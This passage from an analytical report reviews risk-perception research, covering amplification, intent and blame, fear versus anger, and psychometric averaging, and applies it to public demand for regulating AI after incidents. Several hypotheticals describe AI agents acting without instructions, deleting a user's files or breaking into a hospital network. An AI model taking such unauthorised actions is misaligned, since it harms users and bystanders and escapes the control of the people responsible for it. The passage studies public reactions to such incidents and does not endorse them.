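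These responses have further effects, such as lost sales, protests, lawsuits and new rules. Kasperson and colleagues list political pressure and changes in regulation as separate effects, which fits the distinction between what people demand and what governments do. Each effect is also news, so it can set off more responses and spread to parties that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French producers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

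The response to an accident can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks. Shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

### Why some dangers cause little concern

Amplification has an opposite, attenuation, in which a serious risk causes little concern. Kasperson and colleagues give as examples smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon in houses, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic substances found in peanut butter. People need some attenuation, because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger in a day, but they also fail to protect themselves from risks they ignore.

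Any theory based only on the qualities of a hazard has trouble explaining how people respond to radon. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, considers strong reactions to apparently minor events especially common with low-level radiation. Radon also exposes people to radiation, but most of them show little concern. It has no operator to blame and seldom produces an event for journalists to report.

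EDB underwent both processes. Its presence in food was among the events that Burns and colleagues' students were most willing to act on. People also breathed it in, because leaded petrol contained it. The US Environmental Protection Agency knew that petrol emissions were a significant source of exposure, but in 1984, amid intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, it focused mainly on those two. The filtering therefore began in the risk assessment, before any newspaper was involved, and journalists, politicians and the public heard from the start about cancer from food and water but not from air.

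A crisis elsewhere can have the same effect. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks. They believe this is the first empirical demonstration of such an effect. An AI incident might therefore attract little attention simply because it coincided with another crisis.

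### Tests of the framework

With a framework that allows for both amplification and attenuation, researchers can explain almost any reaction after the fact by calling a strong reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation. To make a prediction, they have to specify in advance which events will provoke which response. Kasperson and colleagues presented their work as a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict particular public responses. Decades later, *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) still describes it as an umbrella for social, psychological and cultural theories of risk. Bryce and colleagues note that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has taken place.

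The word "amplification" also suggests that the public distorts a signal that was originally correct. Kasperson and colleagues reject this reading and deny that there is a "true" risk apart from how people think about it. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, nevertheless question what they see as the framework's normative approach to trust and risk perception.

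Some parts of the process can be tested. Jagiello and Hills (2018) report that when Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain, the risk in the message became more prominent as it passed from person to person. This supports the claim about personal networks, at least for one kind of message.

Burns and colleagues tested much more of the framework at once. They took 108 events, including reports of danger as well as accidents, from an index of *New York Times* stories. Almost all were from North America between 1976 and 1987. Three experts rated the physical consequences. Students read a very short description of each event, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination." They rated how much danger other people faced from similar future events, how badly those in charge were managing such risks, and how they themselves would respond.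 Their response included worry, practical action, and political involvement such as signing a petition or writing to officials, which comes fairly close to demand for regulation. A panel of 12 professionals judged each event's political and economic impact.

The researchers then fitted a structural model, which estimates a chain of relationships together. The scale of the event, expected future risk and perceived incompetence accounted for 71% of the variation in public response. Scale means the number of people and the size of the area exposed to harm. The number of people killed or injured had no significant direct effect. The students were much less willing to act after a van and a pickup truck collided and killed five people (1.15 out of a possible 8) than after the news of EDB in food (5.08).

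An event's scale, meaning how many people it put in danger, affected the response both directly and through what the event signaled about future risk. An event one standard deviation larger in scale directly produced a response 0.44 standard deviations stronger. It also raised expected future risk by 0.66 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of expected future risk strengthened the response by 0.24. This indirect effect added 0.66 × 0.24, or about 0.16, for a total of 0.60. Perceived incompetence influenced the response almost as much as scale did.

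Several features of the study probably make the signal look more important than it is. The same pool of students rated future risk, incompetence and their own response, so someone in a gloomy mood would rate all three higher, whereas outside experts scored the casualties. Most of the events also had few casualties. The average score was 1.71 on a nine-point scale, and an airliner crash that killed 137 people got only a 4. An effect of casualties is hard to detect when the scores vary so little. When the researchers repeated the study with new students and a new panel, the general structure held up but many of the coefficients changed.

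A more serious gap for the argument about novelty is that Burns and colleagues didn't include dread or unfamiliarity in their model. They suggest that incompetence and future risk may be broader concerns that include both. The model supports the idea that people respond to an accident as a warning, but it can't confirm that accidents with new technologies give the strongest warnings. The evidence for that claim is still mainly the 1984 study of 78 students.

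The model also couldn't test whether news coverage increases fear, because many respondents had probably never heard of the events. Bryce and colleagues studied the coverage and identified 14 signal events that stood out from general risk news in their categories. Two of them, the "War on Terror" and COVID-19, spread across several categories of news. This is good evidence that some events dominate the news far beyond their own subject, but article counts can't show how many readers changed their minds.

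### When similar incidents repeat

If novelty drives people's reaction to an accident, they should react less to each further accident of the same kind, a decline psychologists call habituation. But a second accident also makes the first harder to dismiss as a fluke, so people could see a pattern and react more strongly.

The evidence for habituation is mostly indirect. Kasperson and colleagues observe that experience with a hazard can be reassuring, as it is for most drivers, because people learn how far the danger extends and how to manage it. The low response to road accidents among the students Burns and colleagues studied fits this. The wish for more safety was also weaker in the 2013 survey than in the 1978 one, although real improvements in safety may explain the difference between the surveys. News coverage of dramatic events also tends to drop off soon, according to research reviewed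 by Bryce and colleagues, but that could be because editors have lost interest, so it doesn't prove that readers feel calmer.

There is also indirect evidence for confirmation. Kasperson and colleagues point out that experience of floods and tornadoes is alarming, and argue that heavy coverage of a new accident brings back memories of earlier accidents and failures of management. The most suggestive case comes from Burns and colleagues. A news item reporting three hazardous waste sites in addition to four already known scored in the top 5% of events for future risk, while a dam collapse that killed 14 people and devastated half a million acres scored in the bottom 5%. The students apparently saw the dam as a single disaster and the waste sites as a growing list. This isn't a clean test, because nobody rated the first four sites alone for comparison.

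Under Laplace's rule, both sides could be right about different quantities. In the earlier example, the estimated chance of an accident rose from 10% to 18% after the new technology's first accident. Two more accidents in the next two years would raise it to 25% and then to 31%. Each accident raises the estimate by less than the one before (8, 7 and then 6 percentage points). A poll after the third accident could therefore find the smallest increase in concern, which by itself would look like habituation, and also the highest level of concern, which by itself would look like confirmation.

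The rule treats every accident as equally informative, but what an accident signals also depends on how the risk is managed. If a second accident has the same cause as the first, it shows that nobody fixed the problem, and the public may react more strongly than before. If the operators catch it early, as they did at Ginna, the accident may reassure people. Whether the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 worked as signals therefore depends partly on whether people saw them as separate mishaps or as one failure that companies kept repeating. None of these studies followed the same public through several similar incidents, so they can't settle the question in general.

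## Involuntary exposure, intent and blame

People can react very differently to two incidents that do the same damage, depending on whether the victims chose the risk and whether somebody caused the harm on purpose. Researchers have studied the effect of choosing a risk since the 1960s, but the classic questionnaires leave out intent, even though it is the most obvious difference between a terrorist attack and an AI agent's unauthorised actions.

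### Risks people choose

Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks that bring the same benefit. Quest Consultants write in *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* that this ratio played an important part in developing later criteria for acceptable risk. Starr also proposed that the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, so an involuntary activity would need about ten times the benefit of a voluntary one before people accepted the same risk from it (10³ = 1,000).

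The ratio looks larger than it might because of the unit Starr used. He measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and people spend far fewer hours on most dangerous hobbies than they spend at home near a dangerous factory. Suppose someone skis for 50 hours a year, and someone else lives beside a chemical plant for all 8,760 hours of it. If skiing is 1,000 times as dangerous per hour, the skier's risk over the year is

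(1,000 × 50) / 8,760 ≈ 5.7

times the neighbour's. That is still a real difference, but a much smaller one.

Questionnaire studies led to a more basic objection to Starr's comparison, which is that voluntary risks tend to have several advantages at once, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Slovic's 1987 article lists control, familiarity, catastrophic potential and fairness among the qualities besides voluntariness that affect how much risk people accept. A skier chooses the slope, controls the speed, knows what a fall is like, gets all the enjoyment and endangers few other people, whereas the chemical plant's neighbour has none of these advantages.

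Ratings of voluntariness and control overlapped heavily in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data. Both contributed more to the dread factor in 2013 than in 1978, but voluntariness added little to Gregory and Mendelsohn's predictions of dread. It is therefore safer to treat "involuntary" as a label for several complaints than as a cause with a known strength.

In AI incidents too, involuntary exposure comes with other factors. Suppose a freelance designer lets an AI agent manage her files, and it deletes a year of invoices. Suppose also that a company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, and a patient who has never heard of the company can't get treatment. On Starr's view, the patient's risk is much less acceptable than the designer's because he didn't choose it. But he also had no control over the agent, got no benefit from it and didn't know it existed.

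Comparing two other people would better test whether choice or control matters more. An employee whose boss requires her to use an agent has no choice, but she may be able to watch what it does and stop it. A customer who buys an agent that he can't interrupt has a choice but little control. The employee should want stricter rules if choice matters more, and the customer should if control does. Average ratings of thirty hazards can't settle this because so few of those hazards are like either case.

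Choosing a tool also doesn't mean accepting everything it might do. The designer accepted that her agent would make mistakes with her own files, but probably not that it might break into someone else's files.

Most victims of all three kinds of AI incident are bystanders. People don't choose to be exposed to a biological attack, and companies don't choose to have their networks broken into, whether by a criminal or by an agent acting without instructions. Involuntary exposure could help explain why people want strict rules for all three, but it gives little reason to expect more demand for regulation after one than after another.

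### The same damage, done on purpose

None of the nine scales in the 1978 questionnaire measures intent to cause harm. A deliberate poisoning and a pharmacist's error could therefore get almost the same ratings.

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, tested whether people think identical damage is worse when someone caused it deliberately. They gave 80 people a story about the head of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. In one version he made the investment by mistake, and in the other he chose it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way, but participants who read the deliberate version rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

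A rating like this may simply express disapproval, so Ames and Fiske ran a further experiment in which people's estimates of the harm could be checked against a known total. Fifty-five people read about a town with a water shortage and then saw a list of the damages flash past, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. They had to estimate the total, which was $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 when nobody had caused the shortage on purpose, and $5,120, or 79% too high, when a man had deliberately diverted the river.

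In the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, the overestimate persisted even when participants could earn money by being accurate. It also persisted when they had a separate space for punitive damages, so they weren't just adding punishment to their estimate of the harm.

The river experiment's comparison is less clear. Scientific American describes the unintentional version as an accidental diversion, whereas the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. If it was a drought, the two versions differed in whether a person was involved at all, as well as in intent. The company story tests intent more cleanly because the same man causes the loss in both versions, but its outcome measure is only a rating.

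Ames and Fiske explain the effect by a desire to blame. They argue that people who want to condemn someone make the damage look larger to strengthen the case against him. In their data, the desire to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect of intent on estimates of harm. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research, points out that this analysis was impossible for the drought because nobody was to blame for it. In a follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske measured the desire to blame more directly by adapting methods from animal research. They found that people who had read about intentional harm chose tasks that let them blame and punish.

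Punishment also depends heavily on intent. Participants in *When empathy leads to aggression* rated how severely to punish someone who had caused harm:

| What the person did | Average severity of punishment |
|---|---|
| Harmed another person deliberately | 54.5 |
| Damaged an object deliberately | 37.1 |
| Harmed another person by accident | 21.4 |

Participants wanted harsher punishment for deliberate damage to an object than for an accidental injury to a person. If people judge AI incidents the same way, they could want harsher punishment for a cyberattack that only destroys data than for an AI agent's unauthorised actions that injure someone.

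Intent seems to matter most when little harm results. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, found that observers blame people more for what they intended than for what happened, and that intention predicted blame better when the outcome was minor than when it was severe. Kupfer (2020) notes that in two cross-cultural studies, people in every culture judged intentional wrongs to be worse than unintentional ones, although the size of the difference varied.

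Ames and Fiske think this bias may lead policymakers to spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition or global warming, but their experiments don't show this. Intent is also useful information, because someone who has diverted a river to harm a town may do it again and find a way around the town's defenses, whereas a drought can't adapt to them. People can therefore have good reasons to spend more on preventing deliberate harm, even if it is a mistake to estimate the damage at $5,120 when the listed amounts add up to $2,862.

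### An explosion at a theme park

William Burns and Paul Slovic compared terrorism with accidents and ordinary crime. For *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, they wrote sixteen versions of a disaster at a theme park and randomly assigned students at a university in San Diego County to read different ones. The versions differed in these respects:

- whether terrorists were responsible;
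- whether the damage came from an explosion or an infectious disease;
- the terrorists' motive (to free prisoners or only to spread fear), or, without terrorists, whether the event was a crime or unintentional;
- whether a terrorist died in the attack, or whether there had been negligence in an event without terrorists;
- whether the victims were tourists or government officials;
- whether 0, 15 or 495 people were casualties.

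Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, describes some of the stories that students read. In one, a suicide bomber kills at least 495 people near a crowd of tourists. In another, terrorists release anthrax near a group of officials, and nobody has died. The students rated on nine-point scales how much at risk they would feel, how well they could protect themselves, and how much they trusted emergency workers and government officials to reduce the danger. They also said which public places they would avoid.

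Whether the event was terrorism and whether it involved an explosion or disease influenced the answers most. Whether it involved suicide or negligence came next, followed by motive and then the type of victim. The number of casualties made little difference once Burns and Slovic accounted for the other factors.

Intent alone doesn't explain the effect of terrorism well here. Some of the stories without terrorists were about deliberate crimes, and the researchers counted the difference between a crime and an unintentional event under motive, which had less influence than terrorism. A criminal's bomb is as deliberate as a terrorist's, but a terrorist group that claims responsibility and promises to spread fear gives people more reason to expect another bomb. The comparison isn't exact, because the motive factor also covered the terrorists' aims, which may have mattered less than whether an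 event was deliberate.

People may therefore react quite differently to AI incidents involving criminal cyberattacks and those involving terrorism, even though both are deliberate. An attack with a biological weapon would combine terrorism and disease, the two features that had the most influence. Slovic reports that students felt more at risk from anthrax than from a bomb, less able to protect themselves and more inclined to leave the area.

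In *The Diffusion of Fear* (2008), Burns and Slovic also used a computer model to work out how such reactions might develop over six months. They imagined a city of a million adults in which 1,000 people are close to the disaster and 500 of them die. In the model, investigations generate news coverage, coverage raises perceived risk, and people then alarm one another in conversation until public agencies and community groups calm them down. The table gives two of the model's inputs for each event and the share of the city still fearful two months later.

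| Event | Risk signal put into the model | Length of investigation | Fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bomb | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Accidental explosion of a propane tank | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

Over 85% of the city was fearful at the height of the anthrax attack, and fear of the bomb peaked at about the same level. Fear of the bomb faded sooner, mainly because the investigation was shorter. After two months, the bomb had left hardly more people fearful than the propane explosion had.

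The model can't be evidence that terrorism frightens people more than accidents do, because Burns and Slovic built that assumption into it. They based the risk signals partly on their survey and partly on conversations with emergency workers. In determining what drives the investigation, they gave the risk signal a weight of 0.85, casualties 0.10 and public fear 0.05, so deaths could hardly have had much effect.

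Burns and Slovic compared their 44% for anthrax with a national survey taken two months after September 11, in which 21% of people said they were very afraid and 23% somewhat afraid, also 44% in total. But the survey was about a different attack, and Burns and Slovic acknowledge that it may not have measured fear the same way.

In Burns and Slovic's model, fear may depend as much on what happens after an event as on the event itself. They normally assumed that the community takes three days to respond. When they cut this to one day, the share of people still fearful two months after the anthrax attack fell to 20%, the same as for the propane accident. With a five-day delay, it rose to 62%. They also warn that even an accidental propane explosion could cause extensive outrage if someone had been negligent.

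### Why fear and anger lead to different demands

Terrorist attacks make people angry as well as afraid, and these emotions can push their judgements of danger in opposite directions. Appraisal-tendency theory explains this by proposing that an emotion comes with a way of interpreting events, which then affects judgements about other things. Fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, so frightened people see more danger. Angry people see less danger because anger goes with certainty about what happened and who did it, and with a sense of being able to do something about it.

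Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested this on 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 after September 11 and reported the results in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. According to an account reprinted in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008), the researchers first looked for real news clips about the attacks that made people either afraid or angry. They then used such material to strengthen one emotion or the other in a nationally representative sample and compared the answers.

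Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This held both for emotions the researchers induced and for those people already felt. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that people who were mainly angry generally supported tougher policies than those who were mainly afraid, although they rated the risk of further attacks lower. In a report carried by the American radio station WVXU (2015), Lerner says angry people feel they will prevail whatever happens. This is another reason not to use perceived risk as a substitute for demand, since an incident could make people want more action while making them feel safer.

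The kind of action people want probably depends on whether they are afraid or angry. Frightened people have reason to want the next incident prevented, for example by requiring companies to test AI systems before release, while angry people have reason to want action against whoever caused this one, through prosecution, fines or military force. If pollsters ask only whether the government should be "tougher", both groups could say yes while wanting different things.

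The experiment was about terrorism, so its angry participants had an obvious enemy. People angry about an AI agent's unauthorised actions would first have to decide whom to be angry with. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, by Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, reports another national experiment about September 11, in which participants who were made angry named more causes for the attacks than those who were made sad. Angry people may therefore keep looking for culprits after they find the first one.

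### When officials handle a hazard badly

People can become angry with an organisation that didn't cause the harm. Sandman and colleagues ran experiments with invented news stories about a chemical spill, varying a government agency's behaviour separately from the technical seriousness of the spill. The agency was open and responsive in some stories, and secretive or dismissive in others, where local people were also described as furious. Readers saw more risk when the agency behaved badly, even if the technical facts were the same.

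This is stronger evidence than the contrast between Three Mile Island and Ginna, because the researchers changed the agency's conduct and kept the hazard the same. The readers may have been reacting rationally, since an agency that hides things may be hiding a worse spill, and angry neighbours may know something the reporter doesn't. The stories changed the neighbours' mood along with the agency's conduct, so it is hard to tell which one readers reacted to.

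If the same is true of AI incidents, a developer that conceals what its agent did could face more demand for regulation than one that promptly reports worse damage. People could also blame officials, though in the theme park experiment, terrorism increased trust in government officials compared with events without terrorists, while reducing trust in emergency workers. Trust in both groups was lower when the attack involved anthrax than when it involved a bomb.

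### Whom the demand is aimed at

These findings suggest that the incident that frightens people most may not be the one that makes them want the strictest rules for AI developers. The argument has four premises:

1. People want to do more about deliberate harm than about the same harm done by accident.
2. They direct much of that wish at whoever they blame.
3. After an attack they mainly blame the attacker, whereas after an AI agent acts without instructions there is no attacker, so the blame falls mainly on the developer or the company using the agent.
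4. Measures against attackers, such as policing or military action, often put no new duties on developers.

Suppose W is how strongly people want something done after an incident, and s is the share of that wish that they direct at developers. Demand for rules on developers is then

D = W × s

In a made-up example, a terrorist attack might score 9 for W with a share of 0.2, which gives 1.8, while an incident with an AI agent might score 5 with a share of 0.6, which gives 3. The wish to act is almost twice as strong after the attack, but demand for rules on developers is lower because the share is a third as large.

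This conclusion is an inference, since none of these experiments measured people's views on rules for AI developers. The premise that people want to do more in response to deliberate harm has the best support, at least for blame and punishment. The premises about whom people blame have much less support. Lerner's angry participants supported tougher policies against terrorism, but she and her colleagues didn't ask them about the companies whose products the terrorists had used.

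The 2013 handgun ratings give the argument some support, since people rated the risk as high but had little wish to reduce it. People who blame shootings on the shooter may see little need for rules about guns. But gun ownership is so divisive in the United States that the result could easily have other causes.

The weakest point is the assumption that a fixed amount of blame is divided among the parties. Someone who blames a terrorist completely can still think a company was reckless to sell him what he needed. Blaming the company then doesn't reduce the blame on the attacker, and the more frightening incident could produce more demand both for rules on developers and for action against terrorists.

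Research on blame gives some reason to expect this. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* explains that people blame intentional wrongdoing more, but also blame those who failed to foresee a harm they could or should have foreseen. A developer would be an obvious candidate for blame if its own tests had shown that its system could help someone make a biological weapon, or if it had ignored warnings about an agent. Small and colleagues' finding that angry people name more causes also suggests this, since they might name the tool's maker as one of them.

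Drug makers' losses after the Tylenol poisonings show that a crime can badly hurt suppliers who didn't commit it. The losses aren't clear evidence about blame, though, because customers may have stopped buying capsules simply out of caution, without blaming any company.

People can also want rules for someone they don't blame. After a burglary at a pharmacy, residents may want pharmacies to lock up dangerous drugs to prevent another theft, whether or not they blame the pharmacist. Similarly, after terrorists use AI in an attack, people who mainly want to prevent another one may support rules for AI developers because a government can enforce them. The terrorists may be dead or abroad, while developers have offices and employees and must obey the law where they operate.

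The main question is whether people who blame an attacker more therefore blame the developer less. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same damage to different groups, vary whether a person intended it, and ask in separate questions how much each group wants done about attackers, developers and officials. A poll question about who is *most* responsible can't answer this, because respondents have to choose between an attacker and a developer even if they want action against both.

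## How much the ratings explain, for hazards in general and for AI

The figures that make the psychometric paradigm look powerful mostly come from averages. Two factors captured 84% of the variation in Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings, but only after they averaged everyone's answers for each hazard. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, one of the paradigm's best-known critics, argued that it explains much less than such figures suggest.

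*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the paradigm leaves most of the variance (how much answers differ from one another) in perceived risk and in attitudes to policy unexplained. It gives little weight to the many replications of the main results because nearly all of them used the same misleading method, which can produce consistent results that are wrong.

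Sjöberg thinks novelty matters little to perceived risk, and results from Gregory and Mendelsohn and from Slovic and colleagues mostly support him. But those results aren't evidence against the idea that accidents with unfamiliar technologies serve as stronger warnings.

He also thinks that researchers have measured dread badly and that dread explains little of perceived risk. The first criticism has some merit, because respondents answer the usual scale about people in general, and their answers may not reflect their own fear.

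### What averaging does to a correlation

A simple example shows how the same ratings can explain almost nothing about single answers and almost everything about averages.

Suppose that many people rate many hazards for both dread and risk. Differences between the hazards account for 20% of the variance in each rating, and on this part the two scales agree perfectly. The other 80% is independent noise, such as a respondent's mood or a misread question. The correlation between single ratings of dread and risk is then the shared variance divided by the total variance:

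0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.20

If the researcher averages the ratings of n people for each hazard, the differences between hazards stay the same, but the variance of the noise shrinks to 0.80/n. The correlation becomes

r = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80/n)

| People averaged (n) | Correlation between dread and risk | Share of variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 92% |
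| 1,000 | 0.996 | 99% |

Dread explains 4% of the variance in single risk ratings and 92% of the variance in the averages of 100 people, although no respondent's feelings differ between the first row and the last.

Whether the correlation of 0.96 is inflated depends on what one wants to know. It is close to the truth about the hazards in the example, because the more dreaded ones do have higher perceived risk and the noise obscured this. But it would be misleading to read it as a fact about people, for example that anyone who dreads nuclear power will almost certainly consider it very risky.

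Averages can even hide a relationship that runs the other way. Suppose the remaining 80% isn't independent noise after all, and people who give a hazard an unusually high dread rating tend to give it a slightly low risk rating. If these leftovers correlate at −0.25, the correlation between single ratings is

0.20 + 0.80 × (−0.25) = 0

whereas the correlation between averages of 100 people is

(0.20 − 0.20/100) / (0.20 + 0.80/100) ≈ 0.95

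The averages look almost the same as before, but a person's dread rating no longer helps predict their risk rating. The numbers are contrived, but they show how little one can learn about individuals from such averages.

### What averages are good for

Defenders of the paradigm can reply that many practical questions are about averages. A government that wants to know which of two incidents will alarm the public more doesn't need to predict each citizen's reaction. A poll percentage is an average that counts each yes as 1 and every other response as 0, so individual quirks cancel out in a large poll, just as they do in the ratings.

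This reply works for the order of incidents but not for which people change their minds. If support for strict rules rises from 60% to 66% after an incident, it could mean that 6% of the public came to support the rules and none turned against them, or that 20% came to support them while 14% turned against them. Pollsters would have to interview the same people before and after the incident to tell which happened.

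A correlation between averages also can't show how large the differences are. Suppose AI incidents seem so alike that they account for only 2% of the variance in each rating, instead of 20%. With averages of 1,000 people, the correlation would still be

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.95

A poll of ordinary size could therefore show an almost perfect relationship between dread and demand for regulation, even if demand hardly differed between AI incidents. This is at least as serious a problem for predicting reactions to such incidents as individual variation.

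### A test with 1,004 hazards

Most psychometric studies cover a few dozen hazards. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced a much larger collection, the Basel Risk Norms, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy. Its nine scales for the qualities of each hazard are close to those used in 1978.

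The researchers fitted their model to some of the hazards and used it to predict the average perceived risk of the rest, so its accuracy couldn't come merely from fitting the data it was tested on. The nine scales explained 81.8% of the variance. This is a strong result for the paradigm and doesn't depend on a short list of hazards chosen in the 1970s. It doesn't answer Sjöberg's objection about individuals, though, because the model predicted averages.

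The familiar division into dread risk and unknown risk did less well. One component dominated the ratings and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, so it alone accounts for about two thirds of the variance (0.82² = 0.67). Dread and fatality belong to this component, but some scales for unfamiliarity, including newness, were related to it at least as closely as to the second component. The second component explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Hussain and colleagues conclude that splitting risk into dread and unknown may be too crude for a long list of hazards.

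The earlier claim that dread and unfamiliarity contribute almost independently to how strong a warning an accident gives was based on 30 hazards. The two qualities overlap more on a list of 1,004 hazards.

Hussain and colleagues also predicted perceived risk without asking anyone about dread, control or newness. They used a large collection of free associations, the words that come to mind when people hear another word, to represent each hazard as a list of numbers. These numbers explained 74.9% of the variance in perceived risk. Adding the nine scales raised this to 91.0%, about 9 percentage points more than the scales alone explained. The nine scales therefore miss something that affects average perceived risk, which the researchers trace partly to the emotions that words carry and how common the words are.

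The Basel Risk Norms are less useful for comparing AI incidents because "artificial intelligence" is a single entry. Its rating has to cover both a virus that terrorists designed with AI and an agent that deletes someone's invoices.

### How Germans rated 71 AI scenarios

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 separate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They surveyed 1,100 people whose age, gender, education and region matched the German population. Each person rated a random 15 statements, so each statement got about 230 sets of ratings. Respondents rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

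The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which 0 is neutral. These are some of the averages:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
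| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| independently drives cars | 68.9 | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| is humorous | −18.0 | −22.5 | −6.9 | 9.6 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 12.7 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |

Misuse by criminals got the highest risk rating of all 71 statements and the worst overall judgement. Loss of human control also rated well above average for risk. Surprisingly, the destruction of humanity rated only a little above average, and below AI that decides court cases (64.6), even though hardly anything has more catastrophic potential.

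Across the 71 statements, how likely people thought something was correlated only weakly with how risky they rated it (0.15, not statistically significant). For example, they thought AI that decides court cases was even less likely (−28.7) than AI that destroys humanity, but rated it as much riskier. Perhaps many respondents could imagine an unfair verdict but didn't take the end of humanity seriously enough to give it a considered rating.

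Perceived benefit predicted the overall judgement better than perceived risk did. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, ran this regression in two ways with the same German answers. They first averaged over people to compare the 71 statements, and then averaged over statements to compare the 1,100 people:

| What the regression compares | Weight of perceived risk | Weight of perceived benefit | Variance explained |
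|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | −0.50 | 0.71 | 96% |
| People | −0.36 | 0.70 | 82% |

The drop from 96% to 82% is smaller than one might expect from Sjöberg's criticism. But each person's score is an average over 15 statements, so much of the noise cancels out there too. Finding AI useful and safe is also nearly the same opinion as considering it a good thing, so the two should go together. The regression contains no ratings of dread or novelty, so it can't show whether those qualities explain much about individuals.

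An overall judgement is also different from demand for regulation, because people can approve of self-driving cars and still want strict rules for them. Brauner and colleagues came closest to measuring demand when they asked respondents to choose one main focus for AI governance. Of the respondents, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, 13.0% chose transparency and 11.7% chose data protection. This suggests that control, one of the qualities behind dread risk, is important to people when they think about rules for AI, but it doesn't show how strict they want the rules to be.

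Older respondents saw more risk, but age and gender together explained only about 4% of the variance in how risky individuals found AI. Adding measures of how ready respondents felt to deal with technology in general, and with AI in particular, raised this to about 6%.

*Misalignments in AI Perception* compared the public's ratings of the statements with those of 119 academics who work on AI. The academics' average risk rating was 19.3, against 34.7 for the public, and they saw more benefit (15.3, against −5.2). They were also much less likely to expect that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity.

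This result fits Sjöberg's argument that experts perceive risks much as the public does, except when they judge risks they are responsible for managing, which they consider drastically smaller. AI researchers judging AI come close to this exception. But the 119 researchers had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of them were men. Younger people in the German sample saw less risk, so the researchers' profession may explain only part of the gap.

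### When every AI system seems risky

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans some, sets mandatory requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, and leaves the rest mostly to voluntary standards. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, tested whether the public makes similar distinctions. They analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States (their abstract gives 1,421).

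The researchers chose 48 systems, of which the Act prohibits 10, classes 26 as high-risk and leaves 12 in the lowest category. The lowest category includes a system that summarises books, and the prohibited systems include one that uses someone's personality to estimate, for the police, how likely they are to commit a crime. Each participant saw four randomly chosen systems and rated, from 0 to 6, how much risk each posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy. They then chose whether each system should be banned, regulated "in some way", or not regulated.

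People rated all 48 systems as moderately risky. Average ratings across the systems ranged from 2.57 for risk to the environment to 3.76 for risk to personal data. People rated prohibited systems as riskier than those in the lowest category for most of the rights and values, but the largest difference was only 0.67 points, for liberty.

Opinions on regulation varied just as little. Most people wanted each system regulated, including those the Act leaves to voluntary standards. About one in four wanted to ban some of the systems that the Act prohibits, but even for these most people preferred regulation. People who saw more risk in a system were only marginally more likely to want it banned or regulated.

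Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want minimum standards for all AI systems. They also acknowledge that the descriptions of the systems were brief, so participants may have imagined several versions of each one and cautiously assumed the worst.

The answer options may also have hidden real differences. Someone who wants a label on book summaries and someone who wants inspectors to check a police system every month would both choose "regulated in some way". It was also the middle of three options, which people without a firm opinion tend to choose. The researchers asked separately how important ten requirements in the Act were, but average ratings ranged only from 4.05 to 4.58 and hardly varied with the system's risk category.

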